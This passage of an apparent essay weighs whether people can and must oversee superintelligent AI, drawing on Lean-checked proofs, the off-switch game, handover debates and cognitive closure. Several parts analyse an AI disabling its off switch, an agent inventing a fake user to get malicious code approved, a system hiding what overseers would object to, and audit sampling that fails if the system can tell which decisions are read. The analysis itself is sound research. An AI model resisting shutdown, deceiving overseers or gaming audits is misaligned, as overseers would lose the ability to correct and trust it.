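Shapiro showed in a 1980s thesis that designers can sometimes put a machine's knowledge in a form people can understand. Earlier programs that derived rules from examples had produced rules that users could not understand. In Shapiro's method, an expert divides a problem into smaller ones, and the program derives a short rule for each. The rules classified chess endgame positions correctly, and people could follow them. But the method needs an expert who already sees how to divide the problem, and people may lack that insight when a superintelligence solves something they could not.

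Keeping to the window can also mean losing discoveries. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed a table for the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, in which many players thought the defender could hold out. The bishops nearly always win, although it can take them 66 moves, many of which fit no principle that a player could memorise. A strict version of Michie's demand would have ruled this discovery out. The demand is more reasonable for a machine that runs a power station, because somebody may have to take over from it at short notice. People might also widen the window by learning some of the machine's concepts.

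### A proof nobody had read

People can check an AI's results most strictly in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar *determinant* is ad − bc. In larger tables, the two still differ only in their minus signs. Those signs make it possible to calculate the determinant quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of rows.

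The permanent has no such shortcut. According to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic proved that any method of computing it using only addition and multiplication needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for large n, where c is a positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, a fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n). Since c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any fixed k, the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

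Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper was 70 pages long and that no mathematician had checked it when it appeared. Experts accepted the result almost at once because it came with about 73,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that checking in Lean certifies both companies' proofs well beyond what a journal normally demands.

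A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check is mechanical, so it works equally well even on a proof from an AI that nobody trusts. If the checker is sound, the conclusion of any proof it accepts follows from the axioms.

Proof checkers can have faults, and in 2026 Lean had one that could have let a false proof through. People guard against this by running several checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof, but he published the results, and anyone can repeat the tests without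 Claude Code.

No checker can determine whether the statement in the code is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

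That slip would come to light, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the code were about values of n that are both greater than 3 and less than 2, a proof would be easy and would pass every check, because there are no such values. So people can skip the proof, but they have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, which may still be a lot of work. Xena notes that a recent Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

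In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true for most people, but the authority is the checker, so they do not have to trust Claude, the AI that wrote the proof.

Mathematicians still want the reasons. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof in his own specialty was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". People also need the reasons to work out what else a method can do. Fortnow looked at how the VP ≠ VNP proof works, which the checker's approval does not show, and concluded that it does not supply a technique for the more famous question of whether P equals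 NP.

### Where the seeds came from

Evidence can nearly settle a question about the past, though no proof checker can verify the answer. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that much of the world's encryption now relies on. The curves came from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Cryptographers suspected a backdoor because the NSA had put one in another standard, a random number generator (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026). Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, said he had made the seeds from a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" (quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026), but nobody could find the sentence.

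In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an unreleased version of Claude without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude solved it in less than half an hour. The seeds came from a standard random number generator, which somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, tested this with his own program. When he set the generator's starting time to 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, for example, it produced the seed of the widely used curve P-256.

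The matches can't be a coincidence. Each seed is one of 2^160 possible numbers. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, and Valsorda never needed more than the first 2^13 candidates from any starting time, so a wrong theory of this kind would produce at most 2^39 candidates for a given seed. The odds against any of them matching by chance are more than 10^36 to 1, and the method reproduced the seeds of all five main curves.

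The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Critics had described a way to plant one that needed a free choice among 2^70 seeds. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had only about 2^30 seeds to choose from. Why the agency published only about half of the seeds that qualified remains unexplained. People can be certain of the result without knowing all the reasons behind it or how Claude arrived at it.

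### A treatment recommendation

Suppose a system advises a doctor to send a man with pneumonia home instead of admitting him to hospital. If he recovers, he might have recovered anyway, and if he dies, the advice may still have been sound on the evidence. The doctor can therefore learn little about the system from one case, but a hospital could learn a great deal from a trial that randomly assigns thousands of patients to either the system's advice or ordinary care. The hospital could run this trial without knowing how the system works.

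Advice that is good on average can be terrible for one group of patients. Researchers once trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, probably because doctors had treated those patients quickly and aggressively. A hospital that sent them home because of the model's prediction would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The model was accurate on its test data, but people caught the mistake because it was a simple type of model that shows how much each factor adds to the risk. They could correct the mistake by setting the effect of asthma to zero.

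A doctor could have found the same mistake in a model whose workings she could not see, by asking how the prediction would change if the patient did not have asthma. She would have needed enough medical knowledge to see that the answer was absurd. But an absurd-looking answer from a superintelligence might be a discovery. She would want reasons she could check against the patient's records or other evidence, or a trial if there were no such reasons.

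### A policy whose effects take decades

Suppose a superintelligence advises a government on how to raise its country's birth rate over the next fifty years. Nobody can test the policy first, and the people who approve it may not live to see its results. Even after fifty years, its effect may be unclear. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980, partly because of population projections by a missile scientist, Song Jian, that few officials could have checked. It abandoned the policy in 2016, and demographers still disagree about how many births it prevented.

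The government can ask the system for its reasons and check some of them, such as figures on housing costs. Others will be forecasts about people who have not been born yet. Methods that let a weak checker test a much stronger reasoner, such as interactive proofs, might extend what the government can check, but it will probably have to trust the system on the forecasts. It then matters whether the reasons the system gives are the ones that actually led to its conclusion, because a system aimed at some other outcome could give an equally persuasive case. Evidence about the system's workings is valuable for the same reason. Officials do not need to know how the system models a population, but they have good reason to find out whether the forecast it reports is the one it relies on.

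People can benefit from a proof or from the solution to a puzzle about seeds without knowing how the system behind it works, just as they can benefit from aspirin without knowing how it works. They still need a way to judge the answer without relying on the system's own claims, and they need it before a mistake becomes too hard to undo. A Lean proof meets this need once people have read the statement it proves, and a trial can meet it for a treatment. For the fifty-year policy, people would have to rely on reasons they can only partly check and on tools that can find signs of deception but cannot rule it out.

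They could reduce the risk by asking for a plan in smaller, reversible steps that each show their effects within a few years. But the government would then have to reject any policy that works only if the country commits to it for the full fifty years, and the best policy might be one of those.

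## What people who understand human needs contribute

A government that could check every forecast about its birth rate would still have to judge whether the policy was good for families. According to the necessity thesis, that judgment should fall to people who understand human needs. There are three reasons to involve them, and the example of an old man with a live-in carer shows how one can apply without the others.

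A carer may shut a man's bedroom door at night because she does not know that he sleeps badly with it closed, in which case he can tell her. Or she may know and shut it anyway because his radio annoys her. Then she lacks the motivation to help, and he needs some way to make her open it. Even if she knows him well, wants the best for him and is right that he would live longer without whisky, he is still entitled to drink it, because she has no authority to decide for him.

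A superintelligence that had learned everything about the man would not need to ask him about the door. He might still need the power to correct it if it did not care how he slept, and he would still have the same right to his whisky.

### What people know about their own needs

Judging what humans need doesn't require having felt the same needs, though some people argue that it does and that machines therefore can't do it. A woman with a bad back knows how much it hurts in a way that her surgeon does not. He can still treat her well without ever having had back pain if he asks where it hurts and believes the answer, and vets treat animals that can't answer. The woman's experience makes her a source of information that the surgeon has to consult, but it does not qualify her to plan the operation.

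People also know ordinary facts about their lives that can't be worked out from an understanding of human nature. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) tested AI agents on tasks with incomplete instructions, where an agent might, for example, give the wrong guests access to a house's smart lock. A superintelligence could understand hospitality perfectly and still not know which of two Davids the owner had invited. The owner can tell the system in a few seconds if it asks.

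This is a good argument for building a system that people can interact with, but a weaker one for oversight, because a system can ask people questions without giving them any power to stop it. The argument also covers only the needs that people can put into words, and a mind very different from ours might notice others.

### How well AI predicts what people want

A system would not have to ask people so often if it could predict their answers. Language models can already predict a great deal about people in general. In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and her colleagues gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a given situation probably feels or how best to calm them down. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of the tests. The same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur,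 a language model they had trained on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for the purpose.

Predicting one particular person is harder. In a study released in late 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But in 2025 a team at Columbia University built similar "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0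 is no relation. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's did.

The two results are compatible, since people's politics and religion come up naturally in a two-hour interview, while many questions in the Columbia studies were about things the twins had little information on. The models were also weaker than those of late 2026, which probably do better. A more intelligent model would still make some errors, because it would lack some information about the person.

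These studies also measure how well a model predicts what people will say or choose, and people sometimes choose things that are bad for them. A system could predict every drink an alcoholic would accept and still have to work out what he needs.

People are not especially good at judging what others want either. Doctors often ask an unconscious patient's family what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley found that imagining oneself in another person's position did not help people judge what that person thought or felt, but talking to the person did. People even misjudge their own future feelings. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found in 1998 that young academics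 expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but those who had been denied tenure were later about as happy as those who had received it.

An overseer who speaks for other people will therefore sometimes be wrong about them. Whether a system should wait for the overseer's decision depends on how often the system and the overseer are each wrong, and a simple game makes this comparison exact.

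### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a machine is considering an action on a person's behalf. The machine aims to do what is best for her but is unsure what that is. It can go ahead without asking, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also defer to her, telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

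Suppose a system that manages an old man's affairs is deciding whether to sell his house and buy him a flat near his daughter. The move is worth +10 to him if he would enjoy the company, and −15 if he would miss his garden too much. The system estimates a 0.6 probability that he would enjoy it.

- Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 on average.
- Switching itself off is also worth 0, because nothing changes.
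- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the man knows his own mind, because he will allow the move when it is good for him and block it when it is bad.

More generally, let U be the value of the action to the person and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The machine's gain from deferring is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the average over everything the machine thinks possible. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better of the two options that do not involve asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person allows exactly the actions that are not bad for her, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad. A machine that wants to help such a person has no reason to disable its switch, even if it is very confident.

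The proof works because the machine learns something about U from the person's decision. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch before a good action as before a bad one, the machine would learn nothing by waiting for it.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the old man is too ill to decide, and his daughter decides for him. She makes the wrong choice with the same probability *e* whether the move would be good or bad. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 15 × *e* = 6 − 12*e*, which is positive if she is right more than half the time. If she were wrong as often as the surrogates in the medical studies, about 32% of the time, deferring would still be worth about 2.2.

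The system gains less from deferring when it is more confident. If it is 95% sure that the man would enjoy the move, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 8.75, while deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.25*e*. Deferring is better only if the daughter's error rate, *e*, is below about 7%.

| Machine's confidence that the move is good | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring is better if the overseer's error rate is below |
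|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 27% |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not, so showing him a big red off switch would be irresponsible. If a superintelligence knew people's needs as reliably as the car knows the way to school, its overseers would be in the toddler's position.

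But the machine's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose the system is 95% sure about the move when the evidence justifies only 60%, and the daughter is wrong 10% of the time. The system calculates that deferring is worth about 8.5 and going ahead 8.75, so it goes ahead. At the justified 60%, deferring is worth 4.8 and going ahead is worth 0.

Making the system defer to the daughter would have lost less than 0.3 if its confidence was justified and gained 4.8 if it was misplaced. Deferring is therefore better on average as long as there is more than about a 5% chance that the system is overconfident in this way. The case for deference rests on the possibility that the system's model of what people need is wrong, including in ways the system does not detect.

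The stakes matter as well. If the bad outcome were worth −500 instead of −15, even a machine that was rightly 99% sure would do better to defer to an overseer who was wrong up to a third of the time. So a system that rarely needs permission to order groceries may still need it to sell a house. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled people who err mostly when little is at stake, which favours deference on important decisions. That assumption may not hold for people overseeing a superintelligence, since its most important plans could also be the hardest to judge.

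### Designing a machine that defers

It might seem that designers should simply make the machine very unsure of itself. For a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the formula

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person is discerning, and less when she is likely to overrule it on an action it expects to be very good or very bad.

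But making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and making it defer more reduced that value by a larger amount when it had more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a machine that is too certain may resist an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to be useful.

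In a later version of the game, described in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first signals a preference, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate from it what the human values. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. The paper therefore warns against building AI on models that do not represent their own uncertainty.

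*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2017) proved that when people make mistakes in their orders, a robot that works out what they want from those orders can do better than one that follows each order literally. For example, a passenger who wants to go to the station may say "left" when he means "right", and an obedient driver will turn left. But the robot needs a good model of what people care about. If the model leaves out something that makes an order right, the robot may override that order. Milli and colleagues suggested that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

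The original game also assumes that the person has all the relevant information the machine has. Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), and found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose a flood will reach the old man's house tonight, and his system has this information but he does not. If it proposes to drive him to his daughter's, he may sensibly refuse, because the evening is dry and the drive is long.

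The obvious solution is to tell him about the flood. Garber and colleagues found that communication never makes the best achievable result worse, but that limited communication can make the machine defer less often. With a superintelligence, the person might lack most of the relevant information and be unable to follow much of it if the system tried to explain. His decision would then be a poor guide even if he reasoned perfectly from what he knew. The finding therefore supports the claim that oversight is impossible more than it counts against the claim that oversight is necessary.

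Overseers can contribute something without understanding the whole task. Overman and Bayati extended the game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. In one simulation, the AI had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava on part of it. The simulated human knew which moves avoided the lava but not where the AI was supposed to go, so when she intervened, she picked one of those moves at random. The AI learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee it there, and the AI reached its goal without touching the lava.

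The human in this game can intervene only when the AI asks. Overman and Bayati proved that under certain conditions, an AI that gains by acting more independently cannot make the human worse off. They treat those conditions as specifications for designers to build into the system's rewards, and do not assume that an arbitrary AI would meet them.

### Knowing what people need and caring about it

The machine in the off-switch game already aims to do what is best for the person. If it aimed instead to fill a warehouse with paperclips, it would learn nothing about how to get more paperclips from her decision to switch it off. It would still have a reason to stay on because, as Russell points out, a machine can't achieve its aim once it is off.

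The AI researcher Richard Loosemore and the writer Rob Bensinger debated whether a superintelligence might understand people and still have the wrong aim. In 2012 Loosemore attacked a popular story in which people tell a superintelligent machine to make them happy, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He thought the story was incoherent because a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its makers had never meant this, and a machine that could not work that out would be too stupid to be dangerous.

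Bensinger's 2013 reply, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, agreed that the machine would know what its makers meant but denied that it would therefore do what they meant. Programmers have to give a machine its goals before it becomes superintelligent. By the time it understands the programmers well enough to see their mistake, its goals may give it no reason to correct the mistake. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it once helped them survive and have children, but learning this does not stop people from eating sweets.

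Loosemore was right that AI could understand what people mean, which many people doubted at the time. Language models usually do, and one given his machine's instruction could easily explain why the drip was a bad idea. But Bensinger was right that this understanding does not determine what a system will do. A con artist has to understand a widow's loneliness to exploit it. Similarly, the AI agent that invented a second user to get malicious code approved needed some idea of what might persuade the person in charge.

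People disagree about how likely such failures are. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) disputes one of the main arguments for this view. He argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A guide dog, for instance, stops at the kerb even though it has no interest in its owner's appointment at the bank.

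Trainers can practise kerbs with a guide dog until they are satisfied, but nobody could rehearse a superintelligence's first real chance to escape human control, so the AI would have to behave well the first time. Carlsmith's position is more reassuring if people can limit an AI's options as well as shape its motives, and the larger plan he defends includes both.

If motivation is the problem, overseers need more than an understanding of human needs. People with that understanding can recognise the dopamine drip as a disaster, but a system that knows what they would object to can avoid letting them see it. Detecting this concealment requires people who understand the system, like the developer in the hospital, and stopping the system requires power over it. A system's motivation is a stronger reason for oversight than its lack of knowledge, because a system that does not care about people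 will not improve by learning more about them. This reason for oversight would disappear if people could be sure, before switching a system on, that it had the right aims.

### The right to decide

Some people would object to letting a superintelligence run their lives even if it knew what they needed and reliably wanted to provide it. In many countries, doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if they are certain that he will die without it and think he is wrong to refuse. The right to decide does not depend on understanding one's needs, so this objection does not favour experts on human needs over anybody else.

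The right to decide for oneself has limits. A patient may refuse blood for himself, but he may not drive home drunk, because that endangers other people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters of giving AI more authority often point to self-driving cars. They argue that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. This is a reasonable argument about who should drive, but it does not show that an AI should choose where people go.

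In October and November 2026 this became a public quarrel between the leading AI companies. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard that became the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He thought people in the industry expected this because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

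In early November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress (quoted in Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a longer statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

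Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their argument therefore does not depend on the AI making errors or having bad motives. They accept something close to both theses and conclude that people should keep the gap between AI and human capabilities small enough for oversight to work.

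### Rule by a benevolent AI

The opposing view, which critics call "handoverism", is that humanity should eventually entrust its future to an AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes how common she found this view after moving to San Francisco. A man building AI at one of the big companies told her he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He said he would have preferred a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everybody dying.

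Teslo quotes a more enthusiastic view from the essayist Scott Alexander. He wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, perhaps by asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

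It is hard to know how many people hold this view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's impression, not a survey. It is also easy to confuse people who expect a handover, like the man Teslo met, with people who want one.

Anthropic's position is disputed. Mills reports that some of its employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She quotes Amodei as saying that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. He rejected Mills's report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026)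 reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

His distinction is sound, but it may be hard to maintain. A government might let an AI draft its budget, then its tax law, then its replies to objections, and find after ten years that no minister could explain any of them. This could happen without anyone deciding to give the AI control of the country, even if every step improved the budget. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar outcome, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

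Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the companies have no real alternative except not building superintelligent AI at all, because every other plan he knows of either leads to something worse or would soon fall apart. OpenAI's proposed limits are an attempt at an alternative, but they would work only if every leading company accepted them and somebody could measure how far ahead of people a system was.

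### Whether superior knowledge gives a right to rule

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines the most moderate claim to authority, in which a superintelligence governs only within a limited area. People already accept something similar from central banks and constitutional courts, whose members know more than most citizens and do not have to win elections. But a legislature can monitor a central bank, judge its performance and take its powers back. Rost argues that this relationship may be reversed with a superintelligence, because the system would understand the people much better than they understood it.

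He draws on the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that somebody who knows better is therefore entitled to give orders. Joseph Raz held the opposing theory that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A driver obeys his satnav for this reason, and he does not need to know how it chooses the route because he can tell whether he has arrived. Raz's theory could in principle justify rule by a superintelligence, but only where people can still judge its record, which they could not do with the fifty-year birth policy.

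In Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, people are unfree if somebody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if he never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Mills reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. A Labrador may have everything it needs, but on Pettit's view a person in its position would still have lost something important.

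Rost tests a governing superintelligence against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience when things go wrong. He finds structural failures in four of them. Better institutions might fix two of these by keeping the system within its limits and making the arrangement more resilient. He thinks the others need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons or ever contest its power. The requirements also tend to fail together, since each depends on people being able to oversee the system. A central bank that escapes parliament's attention may still have to answer to the courts, but a superintelligence that nobody understands would escape both.

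A supporter of handover could answer that these theories were made for human rulers, who are often selfish or mistaken, and that it would be perverse to let children die of curable diseases for the sake of self-government. This objection is serious if people have to choose between saving lives and governing themselves. But a superintelligence could find the cures and leave people to decide whether to use them, as Amodei's distinction allows. People would face that choice only where they would refuse something that would save them or take too long to decide.

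The right to decide supports the necessity thesis only if people need to run their own lives, as well as to be healthy and safe. If they do, a superintelligence that ran their lives for them could not be fully useful, however well it did everything else. Otherwise, it could be very useful and still have no right to rule. This need probably varies with the decision, since many people would happily let a machine choose their insurance but would object if it chose whom they married.

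People might also choose to give up their right to decide. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it for good. A vote to hand control of the future to an AI would raise the same difficulty, and it would also bind people who voted against it or were not yet born. A parliament that regrets making its central bank independent can change the law, because its members can see what has happened to prices and the bank cannot block the change.

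## How large a gap in cognitive capacity could be, and of what kind

A member of parliament who doesn't understand interest rates can ask an economist to explain them. Whether explanations could also close the gap between people and a superintelligence depends on what its advantage consists of.

- *Speed*: the system does what a person could do, but in much less time.
- *Scale*: it does far more at once, because it runs as many copies or holds far more in memory.
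- *Quality*: it has ideas that its overseers could not grasp however long they had.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same division in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system might have all three advantages, but only an advantage in quality would stop people from understanding it even if they had unlimited time.

### Speed and scale

If a system is merely fast, like Wiener's bottle factory, people can make it wait. US stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, so that people have time to find out what is happening. How much a delay matters depends on the task. A cure for cancer is still worth having a year late, but a program defending a hospital's computers against an attack is useless if it has to wait until morning for approval.

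Delay does not help much when the problem is scale, because the work keeps piling up. An insurer whose AI decides a million claims a day cannot have people read them all, but they can read a random sample. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only ten of the million are wrong, that chance falls to about 0.3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but will probably miss rare disasters. It also fails if the system can tell which decisions people will read.

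Overseers can also work from summaries, as a minister works from her department's reports. A summary may leave out what the overseer most needs to know, by accident or on purpose, so someone has to check some summaries against the full record.

A large enough difference in scale can look like a difference in quality. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 175,187 modules. A mathematician who read one module an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 88 years to read them all. She might be able to understand every step and still never understand the whole proof. A large team could divide up the reading, but each member would have to trust the others' work.

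### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a gap in quality could exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people can explain anything that can be explained. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch replied that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

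Deutsch draws the rest of his argument from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He holds that the brain is universal in this sense, and that positing something beyond such a mind amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained at all. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he responded to the worry that superior minds might be to us as we are to ants by saying that part of the difference is only hardware, which people can add.

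But a person can run a program without understanding it. If a system performs a million billion operations a second, someone doing one operation a second on paper would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work, and might understand nothing at the end. An objection on the same LessWrong page is that the understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together, not to the person alone.

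This matters for oversight because a person is supposed to make the judgment. An engineer who uses a calculator knows what it does and remains responsible for the conclusion. If the tool that closes the gap is another AI she cannot follow, she and the AI together may understand the system even though she herself does not. Deutsch's claim also includes no time limit on understanding. An overseer has to understand a plan before it takes effect, so being able to understand it in a thousand years would help little.

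The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. A dog is closed to the properties of electrons, and McGinn thinks people are closed in the same way to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and consciousness cannot be understood that way. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued more generally that the structure of any finite mind limits what it can think. If he was right, a superintelligence would also have blind spots, though perhaps different ones from ours.

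Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn's evidence is mostly people's bewilderment. He describes how the "head spins" when people think about consciousness, but this shows only that they would struggle to make sense of the true theory, not that they could never find it. Mathematicians, for example, can prove that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, although probably none of them can picture one.

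Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that McGinn considers a single brain on its own, whereas people think with writing, mathematics, instruments and each other. Probably no physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, but physicists as a group do. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans, who had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have hardly changed since, but people now understand it. Anyone who says that a problem is beyond human understanding therefore has to show that no combination of tools could help, including tools nobody has invented. Boudry and colleagues expect progress to take increasing effort near the limits of understanding rather than stop abruptly.

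They are right that McGinn shouldn't be as confident as he sounds. But they also accept that some things may turn out to be beyond people, and for an overseer, understanding something too slowly can be as bad as never understanding it. Physicists had centuries to work up to curved space-time. A government that needed even fifty years to understand a superintelligence's plan would have to approve or reject it before then.

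### Quantum physics as a test

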